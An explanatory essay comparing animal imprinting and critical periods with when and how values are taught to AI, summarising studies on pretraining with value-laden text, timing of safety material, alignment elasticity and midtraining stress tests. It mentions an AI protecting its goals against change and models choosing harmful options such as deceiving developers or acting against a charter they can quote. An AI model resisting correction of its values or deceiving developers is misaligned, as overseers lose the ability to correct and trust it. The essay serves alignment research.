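In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses how people might give an artificial intelligence (AI) goals they would approve of, which he calls the value-loading problem. A simple machine may be unable to represent anything as complicated as human well-being, but a highly intelligent one may resist attempts to change its goals. One possible solution, associative value accretion, is to build a machine that acquires values from experience, as people seem to.

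Bostrom thinks people are born with a few simple preferences, such as a dislike of painful things, and with dispositions to acquire others. A woman may come to care about her husband's well-being although her genes don't specify him, or even the concepts of a person and of well-being. Her brain develops those concepts as she grows up. Something inborn must lead her to value people rather than other things she has learned about, such as flowerpots.

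His simpler example is filial imprinting. A chick's genes dispose it to become attached, soon after hatching, to something that moves in a suitable way, and experience determines what that thing is. He uses this to show that genes can provide a way of acquiring a goal without specifying the goal. The experiments that reversed chicks' preferences don't affect his argument, because it doesn't depend on the attachment being permanent. The chick's preference for heads supports his argument, because it means the disposition includes a rough target.

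Bostrom doubts that programmers could copy the human version. Evolution took a very long time to produce it, and it is probably too closely fitted to the human brain to work in a different kind of machine. It might work in a detailed computer simulation of a brain, but then it would be easier to simulate an adult who already has values. He leaves open whether someone could design an artificial substitute.

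Bostrom also suggests that an AI might switch off the mechanism by which it acquires values, to protect the goals it already has. Its designers would want this to happen after it had acquired the right values but before others displaced them. This resembles the end of a sensitive period, although Bostrom doesn't make that comparison.

People don't usually try to stop their values from changing. In *Superintelligence 20*, an online reading-group discussion of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one reader summarizes his explanation as partly that people are not well described as maximizing a fixed goal, and asks why an AI should be any different. Another reader suggests that people can't alter themselves reliably and underestimate how much their values will change. If that is the reason, an AI that could edit itself might well try to keep its values from changing.

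The same discussion quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thinks Bostrom exaggerates the difficulty. Davis argues that an AI clever enough to manipulate people would have to understand what they consider moral. Its designers could then tell it to do nothing that most of the people on a list of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. But understanding what people consider moral doesn't ensure acting on it, since a swindler understands this about his victims too. Davis finds it hard to see why getting a machine to follow a morality it understands should be a technical problem, while Bostrom thinks this is a large part of the problem.

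### A circuit for imprinting

A young bird has a simpler version of this problem. It has to connect what it has learned about the world to what it wants. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a way for a brain to do this. He assumes that an animal learns most of its picture of the world from scratch. The nerve cells that represent its mother take on that role only during its life, so its genes can't specify in advance which cells those will be. Learning alone isn't enough, because the learner also needs a signal when it has got the right answer.

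Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that the genes build, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Connections that he calls thought assessors link the two parts. The genes determine where each one leads, but what activates it depends on experience. His gosling circuit uses one of these, labelled "mommy", and works in four steps.

1. A crude inborn detector, in the area of the midbrain called the optic tectum, responds to anything roughly like a mother. It can't be very discerning, since boots and boxes get past it.
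2. During a critical period, which Byrnes puts at 13 to 16 hours after hatching, the detector sends a teaching signal whenever it finds such an object. The assessor's connections then change so that whatever the gosling is seeing at that moment produces a high "mommy" score.
3. When the period ends, the teaching signal stops for good and the assessor no longer changes.
4. The inborn part of the brain uses the score to reward the gosling for being near the object, for looking at it, and for planning to get closer.

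The second and third steps amount to supervised learning with a switch. In a simple form:

change in score = switch × learning rate × (1 − present score)

Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the switch is at 1 during the critical period. A boot that starts with a score of 0 reaches 0.5 after one teaching signal, 0.75 after two and 0.88 after three. When the period ends, the switch goes to 0 and the boot keeps its score. A goose that arrives the next day can't earn a score of its own, though it may get part of the boot's score if it looks like a boot.

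The separation between a crude detector and a learned memory fits the evidence from chicks well. Chicks without an IMM, the brain area that stores the memory of the imprinting object, were still drawn to hens but could not recognize a particular one. The permanent switch fits badly, because chicks can imprint later than 16 hours after hatching and can come to prefer a second object after days with a first. A more realistic circuit would need a switch that closes gradually and can open again.

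A reader of Byrnes's post raised a related objection. The gosling should keep learning its mother's voice and smell after the period ends, and its picture of the world will also change. An assessor that stays fixed will become less accurate as the concepts feeding it change, which the reader thought would be a serious problem for an AI that learns quickly. Byrnes suggested a rule that strengthens any match the system is already more than 95 per cent sure of, but he thought the rule might also drift until it responded to meaningless patterns.

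Byrnes says that he hasn't read the literature on imprinting deeply enough to know whether the circuit is correct. He told the reader that he was speculating about geese, not human family bonds, which for all he knows may have nothing in common with imprinting. He later wrote that the Westermarck effect, the sexual indifference between people who grew up together, might work in a similar way.

Nothing in the circuit requires living cells. An engineer could give a robot a crude detector, a learned output and a switch on a timer, so a machine would lack the timing and the template only if nobody built them in. The detector is the hard part to design. A chick's detector can be crude because the large moving thing beside a nest is nearly always its mother, but it is much less obvious what a crude detector for honesty would respond to.

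### Periods in artificial networks

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections whose strengths change during training. Researchers can test whether the same experience has different effects early and late in training.

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto trained networks to sort small photographs into ten categories. They blurred the photographs for the first part of training, then used sharp ones for another 160 passes through the collection. Networks that had spent their first 140 passes on blurred photographs ended up getting more than 18 per cent of new photographs wrong, compared with about 6 per cent for networks that had seen only sharp ones. The harm was lasting if the blur had continued beyond about the first 40 to 60 passes.

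Networks recovered quickly from early training on photographs that were upside down or had the wrong labels. Random noise in place of photographs also harmed them less than blur did, apparently because a network trained on blurred pictures learns to process images in a way that suits blur, while one trained on noise learns little.

The critical period in these networks came from learning itself, as in the 1994 computer model of imprinting. Nobody had programmed them to become less flexible. Achille and his colleagues compared their results with experiments on kittens that had one eye closed, and suggested that critical periods in animals may depend on how any network takes in information as well as on the brain's chemistry.

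Language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next word or part of a word in a text, gave a different result. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2025), Ionut Constantinescu and colleagues trained models on one language and introduced a second at different times. People usually find a new language harder to learn after childhood, but the models learned the second language no worse when it came later. Once they stopped getting text in the first language, they also forgot much of it, which adults rarely do.

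The models showed a critical period only when the researchers imposed one by penalizing changes, partway through training, to the connections that mattered most for the first language. The models then became worse at learning the second language and better at keeping the first. Constantinescu and colleagues concluded that learning a first language does not by itself close the period for learning a second, and that their results are consistent with an inborn mechanism in people.

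These two findings are compatible. Blur deprives a network of fine detail that it will need later, whereas a first language teaches a model much that helps with a second. Early deprivation can therefore do lasting harm in a network that has no trouble learning something new. Neither experiment bears directly on values, because the networks were learning to see or to predict words, and the researchers defined the right answers.

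### Chicks and machines with the same view

Animals and machines usually learn from very different experiences, which makes it hard to compare what they bring to learning. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University addresses this by giving them nearly the same experience. It raises newborn chicks in chambers where the only object moves on a screen, then builds a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine and records what a chick would see as it moved around.

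In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood used such recordings to train vision transformers, a type of network with few built-in assumptions about images. The networks learned to treat pictures that came close together in time as similar, and could then recognize the object from new angles, as the chicks could. Chicks also seem to link views that follow each other closely, so they may learn by much the same rule.

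However, the researchers had to train a separate classifier on a network's output to find out what the network had learned, whereas the chicks showed that they recognized the object by going to it. A network that only recognizes an object has no tendency to approach it, and so has nothing like an attachment.

Another experiment from the laboratory, *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for View-Invariant Object Recognition* (2023), used simulated animals that could move. They learned by reinforcement, with rewards from a built-in motivation rather than from reaching a goal the researchers had set. These agents came to stay near the object they had grown up with, which the researchers compare to imprinting. But they were much worse at recognizing it from new angles than chicks were, and they differed more from one another than chicks did.

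An attachment to a familiar object can therefore develop in a machine without a timer or a detector for heads. But the researchers built in the motivation, and without some source of reward, nothing would have led the agents to approach any object. Similarly, Bateson found that naive chicks work for the sight of a conspicuous object before they are attached to any.

In *Priors in Animal and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Elisabetta Versace and colleagues argue that inborn preferences direct a young animal's attention to what it most needs to learn about. They suggest that designers could give machines similar starting points so that they learn from less experience. Their argument is about efficient learning, so it would apply equally to a machine with harmful goals.

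### When value-related text enters training

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast amount of text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Many developers end this stage with midtraining on a smaller selection of text. In post-training, they use example conversations and rewards to teach the model to act as an assistant. They also do most of the deliberate teaching of values at this stage, after the model has learned nearly everything else.

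Some researchers want to start teaching values earlier in training. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, propose bringing up a model "much like a child", with values built into its training and experiences in a planned order. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) likewise proposes teaching an AI values in stages, at a level that suits its abilities at the time, until breaking them becomes mentally intolerable for it. Neither paper tests its proposal with experiments. The hope that early values will become too deep to remove is close to what Lorenz claimed about imprinting, though neither paper bases its argument on his work.

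Pretraining text can clearly affect how a model later behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) on about 550 billion tokens, varying only what the text said about AI systems. For two of the models, they added synthetic stories, articles and papers, about 1 per cent of the text, in which AIs behave either badly or well in difficult situations. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of dilemmas with one acceptable and one harmful option, such as deceiving its developers. The added text included documents about situations similar to some of the dilemmas but not others.

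| Text about AI during training | Harmful choices, dilemmas with matching documents | Harmful choices, other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations that the added documents did not cover and persisted after the models had the same post-training. When the researchers instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model whose training included documents about well-behaved AI chose the harmful option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

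The timing made little difference. Tice and colleagues gave some models the good examples only in midtraining, and others only in a short extra stage that made up the last 1 per cent of training before post-training. After post-training, models that had read good examples throughout made the harmful choice in 13.2 per cent of cases. Models that had read them only in the short extra stage did so in 15.2 per cent, though they had seen about a tenth as much of this text. If there was a sensitive period for learning from these examples, it had not closed by the end of pretraining.

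Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that timing had a large effect. The paper's three senior researchers had all helped propose raising models like children. The group wrote a constitution, a list of values and rules for an assistant, and had a separate model write first-person comments of about 50 tokens on roughly a tenth of the pretraining documents in light of it. One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on these comments throughout its 500 billion tokens of training, and another was trained on the same comments only at the end. Both then had the same post-training.

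The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. The model trained on the comments from the start prioritized truthfulness and justice in its choices, while the model trained on them late prioritized learning and creativity, as did models never trained on them. The early model also chose risky options about 19 percentage points less often than the late one. In a smaller version of the experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, this gap was about 4 points.

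However, the model that read the comments only at the end resisted jailbreaks at least as well as the model that read them early. Jailbreaks are attempts to trick a model into helping with something harmful. So the late model had learned from the comments, but what it learned did not change how it ranked its values.

Minder and colleagues say that such effects of timing "might resemble critical periods in vision". They don't compare them to imprinting, which is a looser parallel. They also found that early comments improved the model's choices in dilemmas only if its post-training conversations were in the same style as the comments. This is roughly analogous to zebra finches, in which a male keeps what he learns in the nest only if his first courtship doesn't replace it.

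The two groups may have reached different results partly because Tice's documents showed AIs making choices much like those in the test, while Minder's comments expressed general values that the model had to apply to new cases. Late examples may be enough to teach a particular kind of choice but not a general ranking of values.

The learning rate, which sets how much a model changes in response to each piece of text, may also matter. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining. Minder's late comments came during this period, whereas Tice's group raised the rate again for midtraining. A falling learning rate is the closest thing these models have to an inborn decline in plasticity, because the designers set the schedule in advance. But it can't be the whole explanation, since Minder's late model did learn to resist jailbreaks.

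A third experiment suggests that the start of training may not always be the best time to introduce safety material. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety material at the start, after 20 per cent of training or after 60 per cent. This material included harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusing harmful requests, and warning tags. They trained other models only on harmless text throughout.

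When the models generated text in the usual way, those given the safety material after 20 or 60 per cent of training gave the fewest harmful answers. When they used a method that discards any continuation likely to lead to a warning tag, those given the material from the start did best. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn how language works before it can learn much about safety, but that it best learns what the tags mean when it has the longest practice with them.

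The comparison is not quite fair, because an earlier start also meant more safety material. But if only quantity mattered, the earliest start should always have been best. Evolutionary models of sensitive periods can also produce a best time somewhere in the middle, but in those models it depends on how reliable the evidence is at each age, and Sam's group did not vary reliability.

These experiments are expensive, so the researchers mostly trained one model for each condition. Part of any difference between two models could be chance. The models were also small by current standards, and the researchers tested them by asking what they would do in short written situations. Their answers may not predict how a more capable system would act.

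### Does later training undo earlier training?

Further training often weakens the effects of post-training. Even training on harmless material can make a finished model refuse fewer harmful requests. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, report that such a model tends to return to the way it behaved after pretraining, a property they call elasticity. Its safe behaviour declines quickly at first, then more slowly as it nears the earlier behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Ji's group also found that models fitted the training data better when trained back towards their original behaviour than when trained away from it.

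Ji and colleagues explain this with a theory based on data compression. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it into a short code. A model of limited size can't do this perfectly for every text, so it does best overall by favouring the largest collection. When further training disturbs the model, its fit to each collection of text changes by an amount that depends on the collection's size:

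size of collection × change in fit ≈ the same value for every collection

Suppose a model had a trillion tokens of pretraining and a billion tokens of safety training. Because the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large, a disturbance that worsens the model's fit to the pretraining text by 0.001 units should worsen its fit to the safety text by about 1 unit. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one much further.

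This return to earlier behaviour looks like the primacy effect, in which a chick goes back to its first object after learning a second. The researchers don't make that comparison, and their theory attributes the return to the amount of training text. It treats all the texts as if the model compressed them together, so their order doesn't matter and pretraining has more influence because it includes so much more text. The amount of exposure can't explain the chicks' return, because Bolhuis and Bateson gave them three days with each object.

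Minder's experiment is a better test of order in language models, because the early and late models learned from the same comments. The early model's lasting advantage suggests that order matters too. When the researchers further trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, all of them made worse moral choices, but those trained on the comments from the start still made the best ones. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored most of what the models had lost.

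In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when later examples, unlike chemistry lessons, contradict a model's values. They invented a world in which a dispatcher chooses one of five ships for a trading run. Some models were midtrained on text about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter, and others on text about dispatchers who maximize profit. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters and was midtrained on 190 million tokens of this text.

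The researchers then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship, so the examples taught the task without showing which motive was right. When the two motives later favoured different ships, each model usually followed the one it had read about before this training. The model that had read about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, and the model that had read about profit chose the profitable ship 92 per cent of the time.

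A few clear examples were enough to change this. When 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, favoured profit over the charter, the charter model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. The reverse change cut the profit model's profitable choices from 92 to 46 per cent. The conflicting examples contained fewer than 100,000 tokens, yet these examples of the task itself outweighed a vastly larger amount of earlier training on documents about it.

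Increasing the midtraining also gave little protection. Longer exposure to a first object makes a chick's preference for it harder to change, but in these models the mix of later examples mattered much more than the amount of midtraining, even when the researchers varied that amount widely. However, they added the charter only after ordinary pretraining, so we can't tell from this experiment whether its effects would have lasted better if it had been included from the start.

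The model that had switched to profit could still describe the charter, and in conversation it endorsed it about as often as before. In a related experiment, the researchers trained a different model with reinforcement learning instead of examples. That model sometimes quoted the charter word for word while reasoning about which ship to send, then chose the profitable one anyway. Davis's proposal doesn't account for this gap between knowing the charter and acting on it. In Byrnes's terms, the model had kept the concept, but it no longer had much influence on the model's choice.

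Baines and colleagues also tested how well a model follows rules that its later training doesn't demonstrate. The midtraining documents covered all seven of the charter's rules, but the later examples, which now always favoured the charter, demonstrated only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed those five almost perfectly whether or not it had read the charter. It followed the other two 53 per cent of the time if it had read the charter and 19 per cent if it had not. For a smaller model, with 27 billion parameters, reading the charter raised the figure only from 26 to 37 per cent. The benefit shrank in both models when the researchers replaced the documents that showed dispatchers obeying those two rules with general descriptions of the rules.
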